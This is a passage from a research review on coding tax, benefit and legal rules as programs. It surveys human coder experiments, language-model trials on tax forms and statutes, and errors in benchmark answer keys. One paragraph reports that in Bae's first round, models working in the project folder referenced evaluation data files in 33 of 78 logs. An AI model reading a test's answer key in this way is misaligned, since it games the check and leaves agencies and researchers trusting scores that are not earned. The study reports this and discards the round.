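Agreeing on terms seems to have helped, though with three coders and different sections each week, some of the improvement may have other causes. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) describes a follow-up with two groups of four law students in Bangladesh. When researchers trained and monitored the groups, 86.7 percent of their rules matched. When the groups worked independently on other sections, 18 percent matched, or 37.5 percent counting rules that meant the same thing. The monitored groups may have agreed partly because both had picked up the researchers' way of reading the Act. Coders can agree on a wrong reading, and neither experiment measured whether the rules were right.

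Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Analysis of the Legal Coding Process*, tested rules on example cases. They trained 30 people, 23 of them jurists, to code passages of Italian law, and only 14 coded accurately enough to continue. Those 14 had an average error rate of 6 percent. Cristani and colleagues attribute this low rate partly to having the same participants code both the rules and the test cases, and they expect more errors when different people code each. A separate tester is therefore likely to find misreadings that the original coders would miss.

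### Small choices in French housing benefits

Even a program that gets the law right contains decisions that the law does not settle. Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani (2022), in *Règles, calcul et politique*, looked for such decisions in France's housing benefits, which go to more than 5.5 million recipients and cost about €18 billion a year. They could not use the official source code, because one version was public but unreadable in practice and the other was unpublished. Instead, they wrote their own version of the calculation from the legal texts and interviewed ten officials at the ministries responsible.

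Programmers' choices had affected the application forms. One form asks for the date of a child's conception, which is medical information, probably because this makes the calculation easier. Another choice simplified the description of an applicant's family situation in a way that may confuse people. A third favoured applicants in a borderline case between two types of benefit, possibly without anyone noticing. The companion paper, *Rules, Computation and Politics. Scrutinizing Unnoticed Programming Choices in French Housing Benefits*, classifies such choices as imprecision, simplification and "invisibilization".

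Tests of the calculation can easily miss choices like these, because a form determines which facts reach the program. If the form records a family's situation too crudely, the program can process the answer correctly and still pay the wrong amount.

The legal texts contained mistakes. One decree gave an amount as €459 instead of €59.47, and another omitted a table of figures. A decree of July 2022 corrected both mistakes after someone reported them. A programmer who followed the first decree exactly would have produced a badly wrong benefit, so a test's expected answer can also be wrong if it is taken from the official text. The officials who supervise the benefits agency had no access to its code. When the agency told them that it could not implement a rule, they rewrote the rule.

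### A lawyer and a programmer at the same screen

Merigoux and colleagues wrote their version in Catala, a programming language designed for legislation. Their method addresses several of the problems in the bankruptcy experiment. A lawyer and a programmer discuss each provision and write the code for it together, placing it next to the legal text in the same document. The lawyer doesn't have to condense the law into an outline for the programmer to decipher later, and anyone who reads the code can see the provision beside it.

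The housing project produced a 285-page document combining 106 pages of law with 7,000 lines of code. The pair spent 50 hours programming together, and legal research and other programming took another 120 hours. The researchers estimated the total at one and a half to two months of one person's work, which is modest for a benefit of this size.

No experiment has compared such pairs with teams that divide the work, so the evidence for them is indirect. The successful mixed team in the bankruptcy experiment worked in a similar way, though it had no special language or method. Bae (2026) also recounts in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* that a Catala program for French family benefits matched the official simulator and exposed a rule missing from OpenFisca, another project that turns law into code.

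A lawyer and a programmer who work as a pair and discuss every provision end up with a single interpretation, so someone else should work out the expected answers for the tests.

### What carries over to language models

Language models are trained on far more law than the programmers in these experiments had read, so they should make some of the same mistakes less often. A current model can very likely explain the Brunner standard and probably wouldn't suggest a student loan as a way out of a fraud debt. It can process the surrounding chapter in less time than the programmers spent searching, and it can interpret the law and write the code without handing an outline to a partner. None of these experiments included a model, so they can't show how much training on legal text helps.

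Borrowed definitions remain a problem even for a model trained on a wide range of text. It may have been trained on dozens of meanings of "child" or "dependent", but without the relevant section, it may use the most familiar meaning instead of the one that applies. Even a model given the full text can misread a clause, as happened with the airline's rule on basic economy flights.

The person who writes the prompt is now in the law student's position. The instruction "Check for fraud debts, support debts and student loans" leaves out what to do about someone with all three. A programmer had to guess, and so does a model unless it first returns a clarifying question. Requiring a yes or no answer about undue hardship also encourages the shortcut the law students took, which was to replace a judge's discretion with a fixed income limit. It is safer for the program to pass the question to a person,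 as only one team's program did.

The coders of the Copyright Act suggest a precaution that takes little work. Before a model writes any code, a lawyer can list the key terms, each with its definition and the provision it comes from. This leaves fewer definitions to the model, and a second lawyer can check the list without reading a program. The list wouldn't settle how the terms fit together, which the coders continued to disagree about.

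Bae points out that researchers usually grade legal programs against answers written by someone who has read the same law, so a model can score well by sharing the grader's interpretation. This problem matters most for rules with more than one defensible reading, such as a Korean transitional provision on small firms.

Models can now also write Catala, much faster than a lawyer and a programmer working together. But in the housing project, the pair discussed the law as they wrote the code. If a model writes the 7,000 lines, that discussion happens only if the agency sets aside time for it, perhaps by having a lawyer and a programmer go through the finished code provision by provision. They would then be reviewing an existing interpretation, which might narrow their attention, as programmers who started from ChatGPT's review concentrated on what it had mentioned. It may be better for the lawyer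 to work through a few difficult cases before seeing the code.

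## Trials of models that turn tax and benefit rules into code

Only a few research groups have measured how well language models turn legal rules into programs, and the results have changed quickly. Most of the code written by models from 2024 and 2025 needed correcting before use. In October 2026, GPT-6 turned US tax forms into a program that, after some automatic repair, gave the right result for every return in a test set written by accountants. The experiments on unit tests and on teams of programmers gave little reason to expect this, but a tax form is also a much easier starting point than a statute.

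### Results from older models

Georgetown's code-writing trial was the last of four experiments, and the first three help to explain its poor results. In the first, chatbots answered questions about who qualifies for SNAP and Medicaid, and raters scored the answers out of 5. According to Digital Government Hub, answers to questions about all the eligibility criteria at once averaged 4.5 for relevance but 2.0 for completeness. Answers about a single criterion averaged 3.1 for completeness. In the second experiment, GPT-4o summarised official policy documents. The summaries were generally accurate but often left things out. Omissions are easy to miss in code because a program can run without a rule it should contain.

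In the third experiment, which used a template of blanks, GPT-4o got every citizenship and work requirement right even without the policy documents, but it made mistakes on the income and asset limits. Citizenship and work rules tend to be the same across states, while the limits vary. Giving the model the documents largely fixed those mistakes. Earlier, when asked to find the rules without a template, the model gave answers that changed with the wording of the prompt, so people had to decide in advance which rules to look for. Digital Government Hub also warns about rules that depend on each other, such as a gross income limit that depends on whether a household member is elderly or disabled. A template with one income limit per household size would have no place for that exemption.

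In the fourth experiment, the researchers judged the code qualitatively, so there is no error rate. They rated the output of the detailed prompt "partially correct" and that of the other two designs "incorrect". They concluded that models should assist experts and developers, who would check the results. Suitable checkers may be hard to find. The two people who rated the answers in the first two experiments knew the documents but were not experts in the states' policies.

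In *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025) tested models on Catala, the language Merigoux and colleagues used for French housing benefits. They split published Catala programs into 591 samples, each pairing one legal provision with its code, and kept 89 for the final test. GPT-4.1 had probably seen almost no Catala in training. It wrote valid syntax 2 percent of the time without examples and 89 percent of the time with 16 examples. The best of the smaller models the researchers trained on Catala reached 93 percent.

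The researchers scored the code mainly by its similarity to the human version, without running it, which can be misleading. In one sample, a model wrote that a rule applied up to and including 30 April, and lost points because the human version had the equivalent "before 1 May". In another, the human version of a rule ended before 1 October 2023 and the model's ended on 31 December, so the program would have used an old figure for three extra months. Such end dates were often missing from the provision the model received, perhaps because a later decree had set them, and the model made one up. Another output left out an exception that the provision stated explicitly.

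Each sample also came with Catala declarations of the concepts and data types involved, which helped the models with the interpretation. Lorenzo and colleagues thought the output was not usable as it stood but could help a lawyer and a programmer working as a pair. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are now far behind the best models, so these results are mainly useful for showing what kinds of error to look for.

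### One function for each line of a tax form

Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law and Order*, gave newer models official tax forms and their instructions. Taxpayers fill in a form's numbered cells by entering some values directly, such as wages, and calculating the rest from the instructions. The 26 federal and state forms in the study have 1,847 cells, of which 1,021 hold raw inputs, and the longest chain of calculations has 30 steps. Writing tax software by hand takes a long time. OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program, has more than 16,000 lines of code, and the US government spent $16 million and over two years building its own filing system, Direct File.

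The researchers' software extracts the cells from a form and creates an empty function for each one that needs a calculation. The model then fills in the functions from the instructions. The result is more than 10,000 lines of code in the proof language Lean.

One function calculates how much state and local tax a person may deduct from their income. For 2025, the limit for everyone except married people who file separately is

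limit = max(10,000, 40,000 − 0.30 × max(0, income − 500,000)),

and the deduction is the smaller of this limit and the tax actually paid. Someone with an income of $550,000 has a limit of $25,000. If the model forgot to reduce the limit for high incomes, a person who had paid $30,000 would deduct all of it. The final tax would be wrong, but that alone would not show where the error was. Comparing every cell with a correctly completed return leads straight to the faulty function.

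To repair the program, the software runs it on a few returns from OpenTaxSolver, which supply the expected value of each cell. When a cell is wrong, the model receives an explanation of the mismatch and rewrites only that cell's function. The cycle repeats until every cell matches, for at most 20 rounds. The researchers compared this process with ordinary self-debugging, in which the model sees the results of running the program and can revise any part of it.

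They then froze the program and ran it on separate returns from *TaxCalcBench* (2025). Experts had written these returns to test the tax software of the company Column Tax, whose program had verified the answers. The expected answers therefore came from people and software independent of the models' code, unlike those in most of the unit-test experiments.

### What the percentages count

The table shows the share of tax year 2025 returns on which every checked cell was correct. In the first column of results, the model calculated each return itself, with access to the web. In the other columns, it wrote a program that then ran without the model.

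| Model | Model calculates each return | Program, one pass | Program after self-debugging | Program after cell-by-cell repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Kimi K3 | not tested | 62.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | not tested | 27.5% | 75% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 (medium effort) | not tested | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95% |
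| Qwen 3.6 8B | not tested | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Han and colleagues summarise their results by contrasting 66 percent for the most advanced model, GPT-6, with 100 percent for their method. The 66 percent is for GPT-6 working out each return directly. GPT-6 could write a good tax program without the method. The program it wrote in one pass, with no test results to learn from, got 95 percent right.

The two figures also seem to cover different numbers of returns. TaxCalcBench has 51, but the percentages for direct calculation fit 50 returns and those for the programs fit 40. On that reading, GPT-6 got 33 of 50 right by direct calculation, and its first program got 38 of 40. Leaving out ten returns can't explain the whole gap, because even if GPT-6 got all ten wrong, its direct calculations would have been right for 33 of the other 40, or 82.5 percent.

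For tax year 2024, GPT-6 got all 51 test returns right in a single pass, and so did its program after cell-by-cell repair. Self-debugging lowered its score to 44 and Opus 5.5's from 47 to 39. The feedback came from the repair returns, so changes that seemed to help there evidently broke something that the test returns needed. An agency that has a model revise a program until its tests pass should therefore hold back some cases and run them at the end.

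Neither kind of repair was consistently better. For 2025, cell-by-cell repair was far better for GPT-5.5, self-debugging was better for both Claude models and Kimi K3, and GPT-6 scored 100 percent with both methods. For 2024, self-debugging was better for GPT-5.5, and cell-by-cell repair was better for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.

A program can get most cells right and still get most returns wrong. After cell-by-cell repair, GPT-5.5's program for 2024 had 91 percent of cells correct but only 35 percent of returns. The main cause was one faulty function that calculated the refund, which affected every return with a refund.

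### The case against pessimism

Among these results, GPT-6's first program is the strongest evidence against the view that models can't be trusted to code legal rules. Only two of the 40 returns for 2025 contained an error, and the model had no test results to copy. If it had often misunderstood the instructions, many of its cells would have differed from the accountants' figures. The comparison could not detect a misreading that the model and the accountants shared, but there were probably few of these, since the instructions are explicit and the accountants work with them professionally.

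Most models improved a great deal by using the repair set, even though it had at most two returns for each form. A few worked cases with every intermediate value filled in may be more useful to an agency than many tests that check only the final decision.

The repair process had some information about the test returns, because its prompt mentioned that the reference program rounds to whole dollars only on TaxCalcBench returns. That detail could have helped with rounding, but it contained no tax law, and GPT-6's single-pass results did not depend on it.

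### Errors that test returns can miss

The 2024 repair returns executed 94.6 percent of the cells but only 44 percent of the branches, while the test returns reached 73 percent. A score of 100 percent on the test returns therefore leaves about a quarter of the branches unchecked, and those are likely to concern unusual taxpayers. Han and colleagues acknowledge that matching results on a finite set of returns do not guarantee matching results for every possible taxpayer.

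To look for differences that the returns might have missed, the researchers also drew 50 cells at random and had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compare Opus 5.5's functions with those of a reference program. Claude Code proved 43 pairs equivalent for all inputs and found a counterexample for each of the other seven. The researchers inspected these by hand and found that six were errors by Opus. In the function for a Virginia tax exemption, for instance, Opus had left a colon out of the label for a spouse's date of birth, so the program found no date and never counted a spouse as 65 or older. This was a coding slip rather than a misreading of the rule, and only a return with a spouse that old could reveal it.

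The seventh error was in the reference program. It used $400,000 for qualifying widowed taxpayers, but the instructions set $200,000. Its programmer may have grouped them with married couples, as US tax law does for some other purposes. Opus had read the instruction correctly, so the two versions differed, and a person found the mistake by checking which was right.

### Why benefits rules may be harder

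Han and colleagues chose forms because the instructions need much less legal interpretation than statutes and regulations. Officials at the tax authority have already decided what the law requires and written it out as steps that an ordinary taxpayer can follow. If a SNAP worksheet included the question "Is anyone in the household 60 or older?", a model would be unlikely to code the age threshold as 65. The study therefore measured how well models implement an existing interpretation. If officials had misread the statute when they wrote a form, the program would repeat their error, and test returns based on the same form could well match the program's incorrect results.

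An agency could apply this by having its policy staff write a worksheet before a model writes any code. Staff would still have to interpret the law, but caseworkers and lawyers could check the worksheet without reading a program. The worksheet might be incomplete, as the law students' outlines were in the bankruptcy experiment. Tax forms have an advantage over a new worksheet because many people have used and corrected them over the years.

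Completed examples are also harder to find for benefits. OpenTaxSolver could provide a value for every cell, but an agency that automates a new rule has no earlier program, and its old case files may record only the final decision. An agency that is replacing an old system could take the intermediate values from it, but the new program might then repeat the old one's mistakes.

The models may also have been helped by having some of OpenTaxSolver's public code in their training data. Opus 5.5's first program got 92 percent of returns right for 2024 but only 52.5 percent for 2025, when some forms were new. This is weak evidence, because the two sets of returns differ in size and may differ in difficulty. Training data would include less code for US benefits, since no US government agency publishes its eligibility code, according to Digital Government Hub.

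### Starting from the statute

Two smaller studies gave models the law itself, although both used GPT-4o to write the first version of the code. Singhal and Breaux (2025), in *Legal Requirements Translation from Law*, used data breach notification laws from 13 US states. For each paragraph of these laws, GPT-4o wrote Python code that recorded details such as who has a duty, under what conditions, and which other provisions the paragraph refers to. This code describes a rule without applying it to anyone. The researchers then ran 22 unit tests per paragraph, most of which compared the model's labels with labels that one researcher had assigned by hand.

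The model produced code that ran for about 99 percent of the paragraphs, and it passed 89 percent of the tests that compared the content of its labels. But it got everything right on the first attempt for only 40 percent of paragraphs. With three attempts, at least one was fully correct for 62 percent, though someone without the hand-made labels would not know which attempt to keep. Some failures may have been harmless, because the tests required nearly identical wording. The model had particular trouble with cross-references and the relationships between rules, which connect a rule with its exceptions.

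In *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency*, Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz (2025) used GPT-4o to translate section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code into Prolog, a language for logical rules. The section lets people who sell their main home exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from tax, or $500,000 for a couple who meet the conditions. They must normally have owned and lived in the home for two of the past five years. If they have to sell sooner, for example because of a new job, the limit falls in proportion. The researchers ran the code and returned the error messages to the model until the code worked.

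The working program still misstated the law. GPT-5 found four faults by comparing it with code that the law professor Sarah Lawsky had written independently:

- It reduced the limit according to how long people had lived in the home, ignoring how long they had owned it and when they last used the exclusion. The law uses the shortest of the three periods.
- It reduced the limit for anyone who moved for a job, even if they had met the two-year test and were entitled to the full amount.
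- It let one spouse's history satisfy conditions that apply to each spouse separately.
- It contained only one of two possible readings of the rule for couples.

None of these would make a program crash, so error messages could not have revealed them. The last was a fault only because the researchers wanted to detect ambiguity. Suppose that a husband meets the two-year test and his wife qualifies for only m months, where m is less than 24. The statute reduces the limit for an individual or for a couple, "whichever is applicable", without making clear which applies here. The two readings are

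separate limits: 250,000 + 250,000 × m/24,

joint limit: 500,000 × m/24.

At 12 months, the first reading gives $375,000 and the second gives $250,000. The difference is 250,000 × (1 − m/24), where m is the number of months, and it falls to zero at 24 months. A test case in which both spouses meet the two-year requirement gives $500,000 on either reading, so it can't show which one the program uses. Tax regulations have since adopted the first reading, and an agency would need only that one. A programmer who had the statute but not the regulations could have chosen either.

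Once corrected with GPT-5's help, the program gave answers that followed the same pattern as Lawsky's across several versions of the rule. This is good evidence that the corrections worked, but weaker evidence that the program is right, because Yadamsuren and colleagues had used her code to find the faults. They also tested only one section of the tax code, chosen because Lawsky had already found the ambiguity in it.

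## Where the expected answers come from

Every score in the trials of tax and benefit code depends on an answer key, the set of expected answers that graders compare with the program's answers. The accountants who wrote the test returns worked independently of the models, but many keys come from a program or a reading of the rules that nobody else has checked. Two studies from November 2026 tested the keys. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) looked for mistakes in nine public benchmarks in which a model applies written rules to cases. Bae built LexTemporis, a collection of cases for grading legal programs against what companies had reported about themselves.

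### A missing zero in a tax benchmark

One of the nine benchmarks, RuleArena, includes 300 tax cases. A model receives the forms, their instructions and a taxpayer's figures, and works out how much the taxpayer owes or gets back. The benchmark's makers wrote a program to compute the expected answers.

In one case, the tax before credits is $7,102 and the credits are $8,192. Under the form's instructions, taxpayers subtract the credits and enter zero if the result is negative. The reference program left out the second step and used −$1,090 in the rest of the calculation. The taxpayer's other taxes exceed the payments already made by $703, so the correct result is $703 owed. The program calculated a refund of $387, and the benchmark marked a model's answer of $703 as wrong.

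Let t be the tax before credits, c the credits, o the other taxes and p the payments. The program computed

(t − c) + o − p,

when the form requires

max(0, t − c) + o − p.

The calculation behind the benchmark's expected answers omitted a step that sets the result to zero when the credits exceed the tax. When Xiao and Cai restored this step, 27 of the 300 expected answers changed. Another part of the benchmark's code applied the step correctly, so the omission was probably a slip rather than a misunderstanding of the form.

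The correction also narrowed Claude Haiku 5.5's lead over Gemma 4 31B from 14 cases to four. With the same answers, Haiku went from 209 accepted to 224, Gemma from 195 to 220, and GPT-6 Luna from 241 to 261. Most of the newly accepted answers explicitly applied the rule that the reference program had left out.

A corrected answer key can still accept faulty work. In one response, Gemma added up five credits and got $8,841 instead of $7,841. Both sums exceed the tax of $6,382, so the next line is zero either way and the final answer matches the key.

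### Errors that cancel

DeonticBench, another of the nine, supplies a reference program with each case. In one case, Alice's father Bob is her dependent. The benchmark's tax rules give her an exemption of $2,000 for herself and $2,000 for each dependent, $4,000 in all. The program also returns $4,000, but it counts Bob twice and leaves Alice out.

The program double counts because it adds $2,000 for every way it can prove that someone is a dependent. It can prove this for Bob in two ways, from the fact that he is her father and from a separate statement that he is a qualifying relative. If a program counted each of n dependents twice and left out the taxpayer, its total would be 2n × $2,000, while the correct total is (n + 1) × $2,000. The two totals are equal only when n is 1. Someone with no dependents would get $2,000 too little in exemptions, and someone with two would get $2,000 too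 much.

Checking intermediate values, as the cell-by-cell repair of tax programs did, would not reveal the problem if the value checked were the $4,000 total. A list of the people for whom the program claims an exemption would reveal it. Because the two errors cancel out, they are also awkward to repair. When Xiao and Cai removed only the duplicate, the exemption fell to $2,000 and the tax rose from $25,055.08 to $25,675.08. A programmer who fixed only one error would therefore see a passing test fail, even though the test's expected answer was right.

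Another program in the same benchmark had to decide whether a married couple's tax was $7,208, and it correctly answered yes. But its tax brackets had no lower limits, so it could also derive $5,820 and $964 for the same couple. The test missed this error because it checked only whether the program could derive the correct amount.

The benchmark's scorer accepted the output of all 618 reference programs that Xiao and Cai ran, yet they found discrepancies in 20 of them. This count does not estimate how common such errors are, because they chose benchmarks whose material they could inspect, had models help with the reading, and examined only some cases closely, without experts in the subject. A program they did not flag may still be wrong. The 27 changed tax answers likewise reflect only one omission, and the other 273 may be wrong for other reasons.

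### Keys that agree with themselves

Rerunning a reference program is a poor check on its answers. OpenExempt is a bankruptcy benchmark about how much of a debtor's property the law protects from creditors. For a car worth $8,200, one part of the answer key gives $4,450 as the most that one exemption can protect, but a later part uses the same exemption to protect the whole car. The program behind the first figure applied the exemption once, although the makers' notes allow two claims. Rerunning it reproduced every published figure, including the inconsistent ones. The conflict between the two parts does not establish which amount is legally correct.

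Some of these amounts also appear in later tasks as steps already solved. To measure their effect, Xiao and Cai adapted 69 cases and stated enough facts to settle the right answer. Haiku got 50 cases right with the published amounts, 68 with recalculated amounts, and all 69 with none. The other two models also got all 69 right with none, and missed only three or four each with the published amounts. Because a wrong figure can be worse than a missing one, an agency that gives a model worked examples should check the intermediate figures as carefully as the final ones.

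A scorer can reject correct answers even when the answer key is right. In LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, the scorer for one set of tax questions deleted decimal points, so it treated $259,487.13 as nearly $26 million and rejected it, though the expected answer was $259,487. It also rejected every answer to a question whose correct answer was zero. After Xiao and Cai fixed both faults, three models' scores rose from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91.

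### The law that applies on a given date

An answer key can also be wrong because its author applied the wrong version of a law. When a statute changes, the old version often still governs earlier events. Many amendments contain transitional provisions, which may keep the old rules for some people or phase in the new ones.

Models have trouble identifying the right version of the law when they decide cases directly. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, used 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from the years after a new Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021. Nine models had to name the provisions that applied, in the right version, from the facts and the plaintiff's claims. The expected answers were the provisions the judges had cited. On samples of these cases, every model scored above 70 percent when the new Code governed the dispute and below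 25 percent when the older law did.

Ignorance of the old law does not explain the gap. When shown a single provision, the models correctly identified whether it came from the Code or an earlier statute at least 88 percent of the time. A hint about the timing of laws raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the old-law cases from about 14 percent to about 50 percent, though Claude Opus 4.6 stayed below 16 percent. These models were not writing programs, and newer ones may do better. But a model that defaults to the newest law could easily write the same default into an agency's code, where it would affect every old claim.

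Selecting the latest document can fail too. US tax authorities publish each year's inflation-adjusted amounts in the preceding autumn. Someone filing a return for 2021 in April 2022 needs the amounts for 2021, but the latest document contains those for 2022. Bae tested the "latest document" rule on 11 tax years, and it chose the wrong document every time. Choosing the document by the tax year it covers was correct for all 11.

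### Grading a rule against what firms reported

The main part of LexTemporis concerns whether companies in South Korea legally count as small and medium enterprises (SMEs), a status that brings advantages in tax, financing and public contracts. Listed companies state in every annual report whether they have this status. Bae collected 10,901 of these statements from 1,677 companies for 2015 to 2023, together with the companies' revenue and assets and every version of the law.

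Until January 2015, the size limits for SMEs depended on number of employees and capital. A 2014 decree then replaced them with industry-specific ceilings on average revenue over three years. Some companies that had qualified under the old limits were too large under the new ones, but a transitional provision at the end of the decree let them remain SMEs until 31 March 2018. A program based only on the decree's main text would apply the new ceilings to them from January 2015.

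The statute also lets a company that outgrows the limits keep its status for a grace period of three years, but only once. Bae wrote the rule as code and measured how often its results matched the companies' statements.

| What the rule includes | Agreement, all years | Agreement, 2015 to 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Size limits and grace period | 87.8% | 83–86% |
| The same, with the transitional provision | 88.9% | 89–90% |
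| The same, with the grace period allowed only once | 89.1% | 89–90% |

The gain is largest in the years when the transitional provision was in force. It is small over the whole period, so an agency that looked only at the overall score might think the provision hardly mattered.

About 11 percent of the statements still disagree with the full rule. In a sample Bae examined, missing facts seemed to explain most of these disagreements. For example, the rule leaves out a requirement that an SME be independent of larger firms, and some companies may have used up their grace period before the data begin. An independent answer key can show that a program is incomplete even when its author read every included provision correctly.

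### One sentence with two readings

The second paragraph of the transitional provision provides that the companies it protects "shall not be deemed SMEs under Article 2(3) of the Act", the article on the grace period. The sentence does not specify for how long.

On one reading, a company can't have a grace period while the transitional provision protects it, but gets one afterwards. On the other, which Bae adopted, it never gets one. For a company that stays above the new ceilings, the difference looks like this:

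| Annual report for | If a grace period follows | If no grace period follows |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2017 | SME | SME |
| 2018 to 2020 | SME | not an SME |
| 2021 onwards | not an SME | not an SME |

A test using a report for 2016 passes on either reading, however many companies it covers. Only tests using reports for 2018 to 2020 can show which reading the code follows.

The wording somewhat supports the reading without a grace period, since the sentence describes the companies and lacks a phrase such as "while they are protected". The amendment was also meant to limit how often a growing company could keep its status, and a further grace period would extend the protection from just over three years to just over six. But the sentence would still have an effect if a grace period followed the transitional protection, because it would stop the two from running at the same time. A similar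 provision added to the statute in 2015 has no such sentence, which makes the drafters' intention less certain. Bae found no court decision or official interpretation that settles the question.

The two readings give different answers for 189 of the statements, which come from 78 companies. The company's reported answer matched the reading without a grace period in 130 of these statements and the other reading in 59. Statements by the same company are not independent, so a count by company is also useful. Of the 78 companies, 51 mostly fit the reading without a grace period, 26 mostly fit the other, and one was tied.

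### When a lead depends on the key

Bae also had four models write the rule as Python functions and varied which parts of the law they received. One selection was a fixed list: the statutory definition, the main article on size and the table of revenue ceilings, all in the right version for the date. Another came from a retrieval method that follows references from one provision to the next and adds transitional provisions still in effect. The functions were then compared with both the author's own rule and the companies' statements. The results for Gemini 3.8 Flash were:

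| Provisions given to the model | Agreement with the author's rule | Agreement with companies' statements |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | 0.968 | 0.884 |
| Retrieval method | 0.989 | 0.890 |
| Lead of the retrieval method | 0.021 | 0.006 |

Measured against the companies' statements, the retrieval method's lead is less than a third as large. Part of this fall is built in. The author's rule agrees with a share p = 0.891 of the statements. Suppose that the retrieval method makes a model match the rule in an additional share L of cases, and that these are spread evenly. In a share p of them, matching the rule also means matching the company. In the rest, it means contradicting the company, because the status can only be yes or no. The lead against the statements is then

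pL − (1 − p)L = (2p − 1)L.

With p = 0.891 and L = 0.021, this comes to about 0.016. A fall from 0.021 to 0.016 would therefore appear even if the extra matches were unrelated to where the author's rule and the companies disagree.

The actual lead was only 0.006, so the extra matches were not spread evenly. Per 1,000 statements, the retrieval method matched the author's rule about 21 more times. Roughly 13 of these matches were in cases where the companies agreed with the rule and 7 in cases where they did not, for a net gain of about 6. An even spread would have put only about 2 of the 21 in the second group.

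Bae compared cases of similar difficulty and found that the gains from better information were still concentrated in the disputed ones, so difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain the pattern. Some of what looked like more accurate application of the law was apparently closer imitation of the benchmark author's reading. This doesn't prove that the functions were wrong in those cases, because a company may have misreported its status. But it means that a benchmark author who supplies both the method and the answers can overestimate the method.

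These results were exploratory, and in the comparison planned beforehand, no selection of provisions was better across all four models. In some cases, though, including the right provision made a large difference. Among protected companies in 2015, Claude Opus 5.5's functions matched 93.5 percent of the statements with provisions from the retrieval method and 34.8 percent with the fixed list, which lacks the transitional provision.

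Gemini often got these companies right without applying the transitional provision. The input included a field recording whether a company had been an SME before 2015, and many of Gemini's functions used that field to start an ordinary grace period instead. This gives the same answers as the provision through 2017, but different ones afterwards if no grace period should follow. As with Alice and Bob, the result was right for the wrong reason, and only cases from other years would reveal the error.

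### Why companies' statements are not the law

This key may be wrong because a company doesn't decide its own legal status. The statements are self-assessments that the auditors of the financial accounts do not check. A company may have misunderstood the rule or copied its statement from the previous year. If most companies make the same mistake, a program that follows the law will score badly.

Bae accepts this and treats the statements as evidence of how companies applied the rule. Some are better evidence than others. A company that reports it is not an SME gives up benefits, so it probably has a reason for reporting this. Six companies stated when their status had ended, and all six gave dates at the end of the transitional period. Of nine companies that continued to claim the status in all three disputed years, eight repeated word for word the sentence they had used for 2017. That looks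 more like habit than a considered view that a grace period had begun.

Extracting the statements from the reports also introduced errors. An audit found that about 2 percent of the labels were wrong, often because the software had missed a sentence denying SME status. Correcting them barely changed the rule's overall agreement, from 89.2 to 89.1 percent. But in the disputed group, the earlier labels had split almost evenly between the two readings, 104 to 113, and the corrected ones split 59 to 130. A small error rate can change the answer to a question that depends on a few unusual cases. Hand checks later confirmed every label in this group that was clear enough to judge.

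An answer key also becomes less independent once an author uses it to choose a reading of a rule. Bae had to decide in which year the ordinary grace period starts, and chose the option that fitted the statements better. Bae got the same result when using half the companies to make the choice and the other half to test it. This check guards against fitting the rule to particular companies, but not against a mistake that companies in both halves share.

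Models can also compromise an answer key if they have access to it. In the first round of the experiment, the models worked inside the project's folder, and 33 of 78 logs contained references to evaluation data files. Bae discarded that round and ran the models elsewhere. An agency that holds back test cases should store them where the model that writes the code can't read them.

Established calculators also have faults. Bae compared the models' code for US income tax with TAXSIM, a research program that computes tax returns. The disagreements revealed that TAXSIM was combining figures from two years when it calculated tax for 2023. TAXSIM also used a smooth approximation for an earlier deduction that the statute reduces in steps, and the models' functions followed the statute more closely.

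### What a record can settle

Official records carry more authority than companies' statements, and comparing a program's output with them can be a very good way to find its author's mistakes. Coppola (2026), in *One Vote, Several Parliaments*, coded the rules for distributing seats in Italy's Chamber of Deputies and ran the program on the 2022 votes. It matched 389 of 391 official winners by name. Patterns of wrong names in early comparisons had led Coppola to find three misreadings of the procedure. One concerned a calculation that the statute bases on the votes "of all the lists". The official minutes showed that the election office counts only lists that have qualified for seats, so a program that followed the statute's words would have disagreed with the record.

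Another clause can be read as three different procedures. It stops a party or coalition from receiving leftover seats in a constituency once it has reached its national total. The text does not say whether officials should finish one constituency before starting the next. If they do, reversing the order of the constituencies replaces six deputies with six others on the same votes. Officials avoid this by first giving out the seats that parties have earned outright in every constituency, then fixing the exclusions once and correcting any surpluses at the end. The record confirms that they use this method. They take it from their manuals and past practice, since the clause alone does not settle the procedure. Coppola allows that a full legal analysis might find it to be the only lawful method, but showing that would take legal argument, not just a match with the record.

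Even official records may be unsettled. The two names that did not match were for seats that the Chamber's own elections committee was investigating. In one case, the minutes gave two different sets of values for the decisive percentages.

Other rules, like the one on undue hardship in bankruptcy, leave the decision to judgment, so even a perfect record of past decisions would not provide a formula. German hospitals must expect to perform a minimum number of certain operations to be allowed to offer them, and insurers can reject a hospital's forecast if they have "justified substantial doubts". Bae found that, among hospital sites below the minimum with no special exemption, 34 percent were allowed to offer the operations for 2021 and 64 percent for 2022, after hospitals could cite the pandemic in their forecasts.

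It helps to find such disagreements before writing the answer key. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine models turn ten provisions of EU law into yes-or-no formulas. They matched the concepts in each pair of formulas, then used a solver to search for combinations of facts on which the two gave different results. A model described some of these combinations as concrete cases. One was a system for police use that infers people's race from their faces. Four models' versions of the EU's AI Act prohibited it, and four others allowed it. The split came from a law-enforcement exception whose scope the European Commission and civil-society groups also dispute.

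This comparison can find a contested clause without any expected answers, but it misses errors that the versions share. For instance, a directive on unfair contracts gives an example of a term that the parties had not negotiated, and two models treated that example as the full definition. Vernie and Grabmair gave the models only the provision, without guidelines or court decisions that might have resolved some of the differences.

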